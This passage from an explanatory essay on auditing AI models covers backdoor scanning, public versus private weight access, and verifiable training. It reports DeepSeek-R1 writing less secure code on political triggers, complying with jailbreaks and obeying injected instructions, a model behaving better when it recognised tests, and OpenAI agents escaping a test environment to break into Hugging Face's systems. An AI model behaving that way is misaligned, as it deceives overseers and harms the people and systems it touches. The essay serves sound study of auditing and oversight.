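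*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) gives a better case for looking inside. The researchers tested whether a concept, such as a person's group, affected a model's answers by changing the activations along a direction that represented the concept, rather than by rewording the prompt. They often found substantial bias where the usual reworded prompts showed little. They then confirmed the bias with another black-box test, which reworded the prompts differently. The bias could therefore be detected without access to the activations, but that access helped the researchers find it.

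In all these games, the researchers planted the behaviours through brief extra training on a narrow subject. Such training can leave traces that make a behaviour easier to find than one that develops gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results also vary with how the researchers trained the model, and that a tool's success with planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

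### Scanning weights for backdoors

A backdoor is especially hard to find by questioning the model, because the model behaves normally until someone supplies the trigger. With the weights, an auditor can search for the trigger more systematically. A scanner starts with arbitrary text, calculates which changes would push the model towards a suspicious output, makes them and repeats. If it finds a short text that reliably produces that output when added to many inputs, it reports a possible backdoor.

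Models that nobody has tampered with can have such triggers too. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) found that they are common in models for working with program code. In one example, the researchers used CodeBERT, which finds code to match a description, to search for code that reads credentials from a file. One of the results had a secret key written into it, which is bad practice. Changing a variable's name in that code from "path" to "filename" moved that result from sixth place to second. Nobody had planted this trigger, so a scanner that treated every effective trigger as sabotage would wrongly flag honest developers' models.

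Even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble if real backdoors are rare. Suppose a fraction p of models have a backdoor, and a scanner catches a fraction d of them but also flags a fraction f of clean models. The share of its alarms that are correct is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoored models but also flags 2 per cent of clean ones, only about 4 per cent of its alarms are correct, so an auditor would have to investigate about 23 flagged models to find one with a backdoor. The catch rate is also uncertain, because researchers can measure it only on backdoors they know about, and an attacker may use a different kind.

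Finding a real backdoor would not show who put it there. Zingg and colleagues point out that the developer may have collected data that someone else had already poisoned, so even a published dataset might not show who was responsible. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a model can contain planted behaviour that no practical test can detect, even with full access to the weights.

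### What testers found in DeepSeek-R1

Outside these games, nobody knows in advance what there is to find. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. It became one of the most closely examined open-weight models, and some of the findings were surprising.

In November of that year, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that certain political words made the model write less secure code. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They sent every combination to the model five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, and had another AI model judge the code. To check the judge, a person scored 85 of the answers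 and found it 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

When the prompt included no political or other description, 19 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 per cent did. Each description was tested with only 250 answers, so chance alone could move a figure like that by about five percentage points in either direction. The broader pattern is more convincing because mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code, though none of them had anything to do with the programming tasks. When the researchers asked for a Uyghur community website in a follow-up, the model built a working one but left the administrators' page, with its users' personal data, open to anyone. A website for football fans also had flaws, but they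 were much milder.

The model also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong. It often planned the whole program in its written reasoning, then declined to write it. The researchers ran the raw weights, without the filters that DeepSeek might add to its own app or API, so the refusals had to come from the model itself. Being able to rule out those filters is a clear benefit of publication. The rest of CrowdStrike's method was large-scale black-box testing, in which the researchers changed a few words in the requests and compared the answers. Arghire reported a similar experiment with Alibaba's coding model.

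The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American government's standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek's models in broadly the same way. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three of them, including R1 and its updated version R1-0528, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

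CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. It could not do the same with GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, whose weights are secret, and safeguards in their developers' services may have widened the gap in how easily the models could be hacked. The evaluation also had a political purpose, and the commerce secretary presented it as proof that "American AI dominates". But DeepSeek's weights are public, so anyone who doubts CAISI's results for its models can repeat those tests.

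Two other papers looked more closely at political censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) got a smaller model, trained on R1's answers, to list subjects it avoids. The list included national leaders, socialism and the Communist Party, and social stability, though parts of it were gibberish. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), people read four models' answers to 32 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. They judged 78 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's answers to be propaganda and found factual errors in 34 per cent. The models all detected the same political content but responded to it very differently, so an auditor who found a feature for Tiananmen Square would still not know whether the model would refuse, mislead or answer.

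None of these studies established why DeepSeek-R1 behaves as it does. CrowdStrike acknowledges that it doesn't have enough information to explain the insecure code, but thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow the party's values, as Chinese law requires, and that the model accidentally learned to associate certain groups with bad behaviour in general. This is plausible, but CrowdStrike didn't test it. The model might, for example, have seen poorer code alongside mentions of those groups in its training data.

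There is more evidence about where R1's censorship came from, but not enough to identify the training that caused it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), summarising *R1dacted* (2025), reports that the censorship appears in several languages and passes to models trained on R1's answers, which points to training rather than a filter. *R1dacted* also tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor. V3 censored about 13 per cent of them. Much of the censorship may therefore have entered during R1's own training, although V3 was bound to look less censored on prompts chosen because R1 censored them. Researchers would need DeepSeek's unpublished training data and records to find out which examples or rewards were responsible.

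## Does an audit need public weights, and are weights enough?

None of the main auditing techniques requires a model's weights to be public. A developer can give an auditor private access, which may offer more than a public release or much less. For example, DeepSeek could search its training data and records for the cause of DeepSeek-R1's insecure code, or let an outside auditor do so under a confidentiality agreement. Publishing the weights still matters because the developer can then no longer decide who examines the model or repeats someone else's tests. But weights don't show how the developer made the model, and outsiders can't yet confirm a large developer's account of that, even if the developer publishes everything.

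### What a developer can give an auditor

The case for letting auditors do more than query a model comes largely from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that tests using only a model's inputs and outputs can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

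With white-box access, auditors can search more efficiently for prompts that make the model fail. These searches can find strings that a person would be very unlikely to type, such as apparent gibberish that gets round a model's safeguards. Some strings that researchers found using open models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, so public weights can help people test closed models too.

Casper and colleagues also describe an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but only on the topics they try. With white-box access, they can train a probe to detect a user's politics from the model's activations. If no probe can do this, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to the user's politics. That inference is right in principle, but a probe can also fail because it is too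 simple. The test is also of limited use because a probe could probably detect a user's stated politics in a capable model whether or not the model panders.

Auditors may also receive what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, meaning the training data, code, documents and results of the developer's own tests.

| What the auditor gets | Questions it can help answer | What it leaves open |
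|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Does the service treat two groups differently? Does it comply with these dangerous requests? | Faults that nobody thought to test for |
| Fine-tuning access | Can a little extra training remove the safeguards or bring out a hidden ability? | Why the model behaved differently before |
| White-box access under agreement | Which inputs most easily make the model fail? What information do its activations contain? | Whether other auditors would agree |
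| Public weights | The same questions, for anyone with the hardware | How the developer trained the model |
| Training data and records | Did the developer use illegal material? What did its own tests find? | How the model behaves in untested cases |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* calls for more than black-box tests, but auditors still need them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it provides evidence about how the actual system behaves and carries less risk than deeper access. An auditor who has only the weights may never see the filters and hidden instructions that affect what customers get.

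Google took a stronger position when it lobbied the European Union in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was mostly right about a neural network's source code alone, since reading the code reveals little about what the model has learned, but that doesn't justify withholding the weights from an auditor.

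### Access without publication

A developer can let auditors run their own programs on a model without letting them copy its parameters. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access. In their comparison of auditing techniques, it allows every attack, interpretability method and kind of fine-tuning that full white-box access does.

Such a system is difficult to build because some results reveal the weights. If an auditor learns that a neuron's activation is 3 and that its product with a weight is 0.6, they can divide 0.6 by 3 to get the weight, 0.2. With enough such results, they could reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes when a developer objects to an auditor's request. They also suggest that auditors develop their tests on a mock model and that the developer then run those tests on the real one.

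Alternatively, auditors can work at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely handle confidential records under contract. Developers already risk leaks from their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire, so auditors wouldn't necessarily add much risk.

### What outside evaluators get to see

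Developers already examine their own models this way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in September 2025, reports that the model often said it seemed to be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed activations associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that its good behaviour partly depended on recognising the test, which would have been hard to establish from its answers alone. But Anthropic chose the experiment and reported the result, and outsiders couldn't repeat it without the weights.

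Outside evaluators have had much less access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), many use the public API or get a short period with a model, rarely starting more than a few weeks before its release. Developers decide what to allow, and access to activations, source code or training data is "currently highly limited". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reported in January that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. It suggests that they would need more than 20 business days for this experimental work.

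Outside investigators also worked under narrow terms after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that summer and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could examine seven questions agreed in advance but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The incident did not trigger California's reporting law, which covers a narrow set of events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk.

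With public weights, anyone with enough computing power could have put the model in a similar test and watched what it did. But the weights contain no record of what the agents did during the break-in, so investigators would still have needed OpenAI's logs.

### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI agreed with the White House to let outsiders assess their safety controls. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes no way to enforce it.

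The companies later set some dates, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. These commitments do not include access to weights for the auditor or a deadline for finishing the audit.

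An auditor could use documents and interviews to check some of the controls, such as whether the safety team exists and has the authority to act. But the companies also promised to monitor their models' alignment. To judge whether that monitoring works, an auditor would have to test it on a model, and might need to examine the model's internals.

Avani Desai (2026), whose company Schellman sells AI assessments, writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Schellman would probably gain from stricter rules on qualifications, but customers would also need to know what an auditor had examined before relying on the result.

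### Who chooses the auditor?

CDT objected to private access because the developer chooses the auditor. The developer can also keep awkward questions out of the audit. Desai gives the example of an assessor who agrees to a narrow scope and writes a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The assessor may also have helped design the controls. If another auditor doubts the report, they can't repeat the tests unless the developer gives them access too.

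Publication removes this veto. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that publication lets regulators, campaigners and corporate users help evaluate a model. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a research organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that has an interest in the argument because it develops open-weight models.

flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a blog post, puts the objection bluntly: "Closed weights still mean there's no independent auditing." That goes too far. Companies give financial auditors access to private accounts, and American law sets rules for those auditors' independence. A law on AI audits could similarly restrict conflicts of interest, or let a regulator choose the auditor and order a second audit. The blog post has a better point about identity. People who download a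 model can check that they all have the same file, which customers of an API can't do. A private auditor therefore also needs evidence that the model they examined is the one in use.

The main advantage of private access is that auditors can examine the strongest models, which their developers keep closed, and can do so before release. Early access matters for open-weight models too, because an audit can stop a release only while the weights are still private. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After outsiders found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because people would still have their copies.

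Regulators also have to decide whether to give a few auditors deep access or many auditors less. Tests by Goyal and colleagues suggest that the amount of access auditors need varies between models. Their lie detectors scored 0.91 using only Gemma's written replies and 0.78 using only Mistral's, where guessing would score 0.5. Full access raised the score by 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. A regulator who tested only Gemma before setting the rules might badly underestimate how much access auditors of Mistral would need.

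### What the weights leave out

Some audits concern what the developer did, and the weights are poor evidence of that. Casper and Ezell's paper cites researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful material and child sexual abuse material in them. Auditors may also need the training data to judge whether a developer complied with copyright law. Records can show who rated the model's answers during training, what risks the developer's staff found and what they did about them.

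Missing records also make it harder to learn from published models. Casper and O'Brien discuss attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering their training data. Filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks in some experiments, but was ineffective in one on gpt-oss. Researchers struggle to compare these results because developers often don't say how much data they removed or how much computing they spent on filtering. Casper and O'Brien conclude that a science of managing these risks needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

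A developer can publish the data and code too, but outsiders then have to trust that these are what produced the weights.

### Matching the weights to the data and code

With ordinary software, users can sometimes check this by building the program from the published source code and comparing it with the one the developer distributes. If the developer has set up the build process carefully, the two files should match exactly.

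Retraining a large model costs far too much for most outsiders, and the result would probably not match the original. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the total to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

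Real chips keep more digits, but they add many numbers in parallel, and different chips add them in different orders. Each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so small rounding differences carry forward. Even an honest developer's rerun can end with different weights, so an outsider who finds a mismatch can't easily tell whether rounding or tampering caused it. Accepting an approximate match is risky because a few poisoned documents may be enough to plant a backdoor.

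Researchers have proposed several ways round this:

- With **proof-of-learning**, a developer saves intermediate weights and a record of the data it used between them. A verifier repeats some stretches of training and checks that the results are close enough. This avoids repeating the whole run, but Zingg and colleagues say the method isn't robust enough to give sufficient guarantees.
- A **zero-knowledge proof** would let a developer prove mathematically that it had followed the stated procedure without revealing its secrets. Producing one is still too expensive to be practical.
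- In **attested training**, a protected part of a chip certifies what program it ran. Users then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have shown that this works only for small models and fine-tuning.
- **Verifiable training** makes the calculations repeatable, so that a verifier can demand an exact match.

### OPEN-1B

In September 2026, the company Gensyn released a model that shows verifiable training can work on a modest scale. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team fixed the order of every addition, the rounding rules, the random numbers and the order of the training data. The team published the pretraining data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for each step. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that almost certainly changes if the file does.

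To check a step, an auditor does the following:

1. Load the model's state from before the step and reconstruct the data that the step used.
2. Repeat the work of all 48 chips in the original cluster, one after another, on a single machine.
3. Combine the results in the original order and update the weights.
4. Compare the hash of the new state with the published one.

The software works on Nvidia and Apple chips and on ordinary processors. If the hashes differ by even one digit, the auditor knows something is wrong, without having to decide how much difference to allow.

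OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion parameters. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 Nvidia H100 chips. This took 29.5 days including interruptions, or 27.8 days of actual training (about 32,000 chip-hours). A standard, optimised training program ran about five times as fast on the same machines. Partly because its training was so slow, Gensyn used only a tenth as much text as Ai2 had used to pretrain the similar OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B averaged 50.1 on ten benchmark tasks, compared with OLMo's 61.5.

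Checking the whole run would also take a long time. At the speed each chip reached in Gensyn's single-machine test, one H100 would take about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and nearly two and a half years to repeat them all. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many auditors share the work. Spot checks would catch widespread cheating but could easily miss a single altered step. An auditor who checked 1,000 steps at random would have about a 1.2 per cent chance of checking that one.

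The auditors also depend on Gensyn's proprietary software to make calculations repeatable. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a tampered compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, could plant a backdoor that didn't appear in the source code. Auditors of OPEN-1B could be more confident if someone independently wrote software that produced the same hashes.

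Frontier models are much larger than OPEN-1B. Training OPEN-1B took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for every token. A model at the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk takes roughly 2,500 times as many, and making those operations repeatable could slow training further. Gensyn also demonstrated the method only for pretraining, whereas developers shape much of a chatbot's behaviour in post-training.

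An audit of this kind can establish which documents trained the model, and expose a developer who secretly used others. Donaghy and colleagues write that it can make someone "absolutely certain which biases may be present". But OPEN-1B's published dataset contains 332 million documents. Reading one every second without stopping would take more than ten years, and the reader might still not recognise the few that had created a backdoor.
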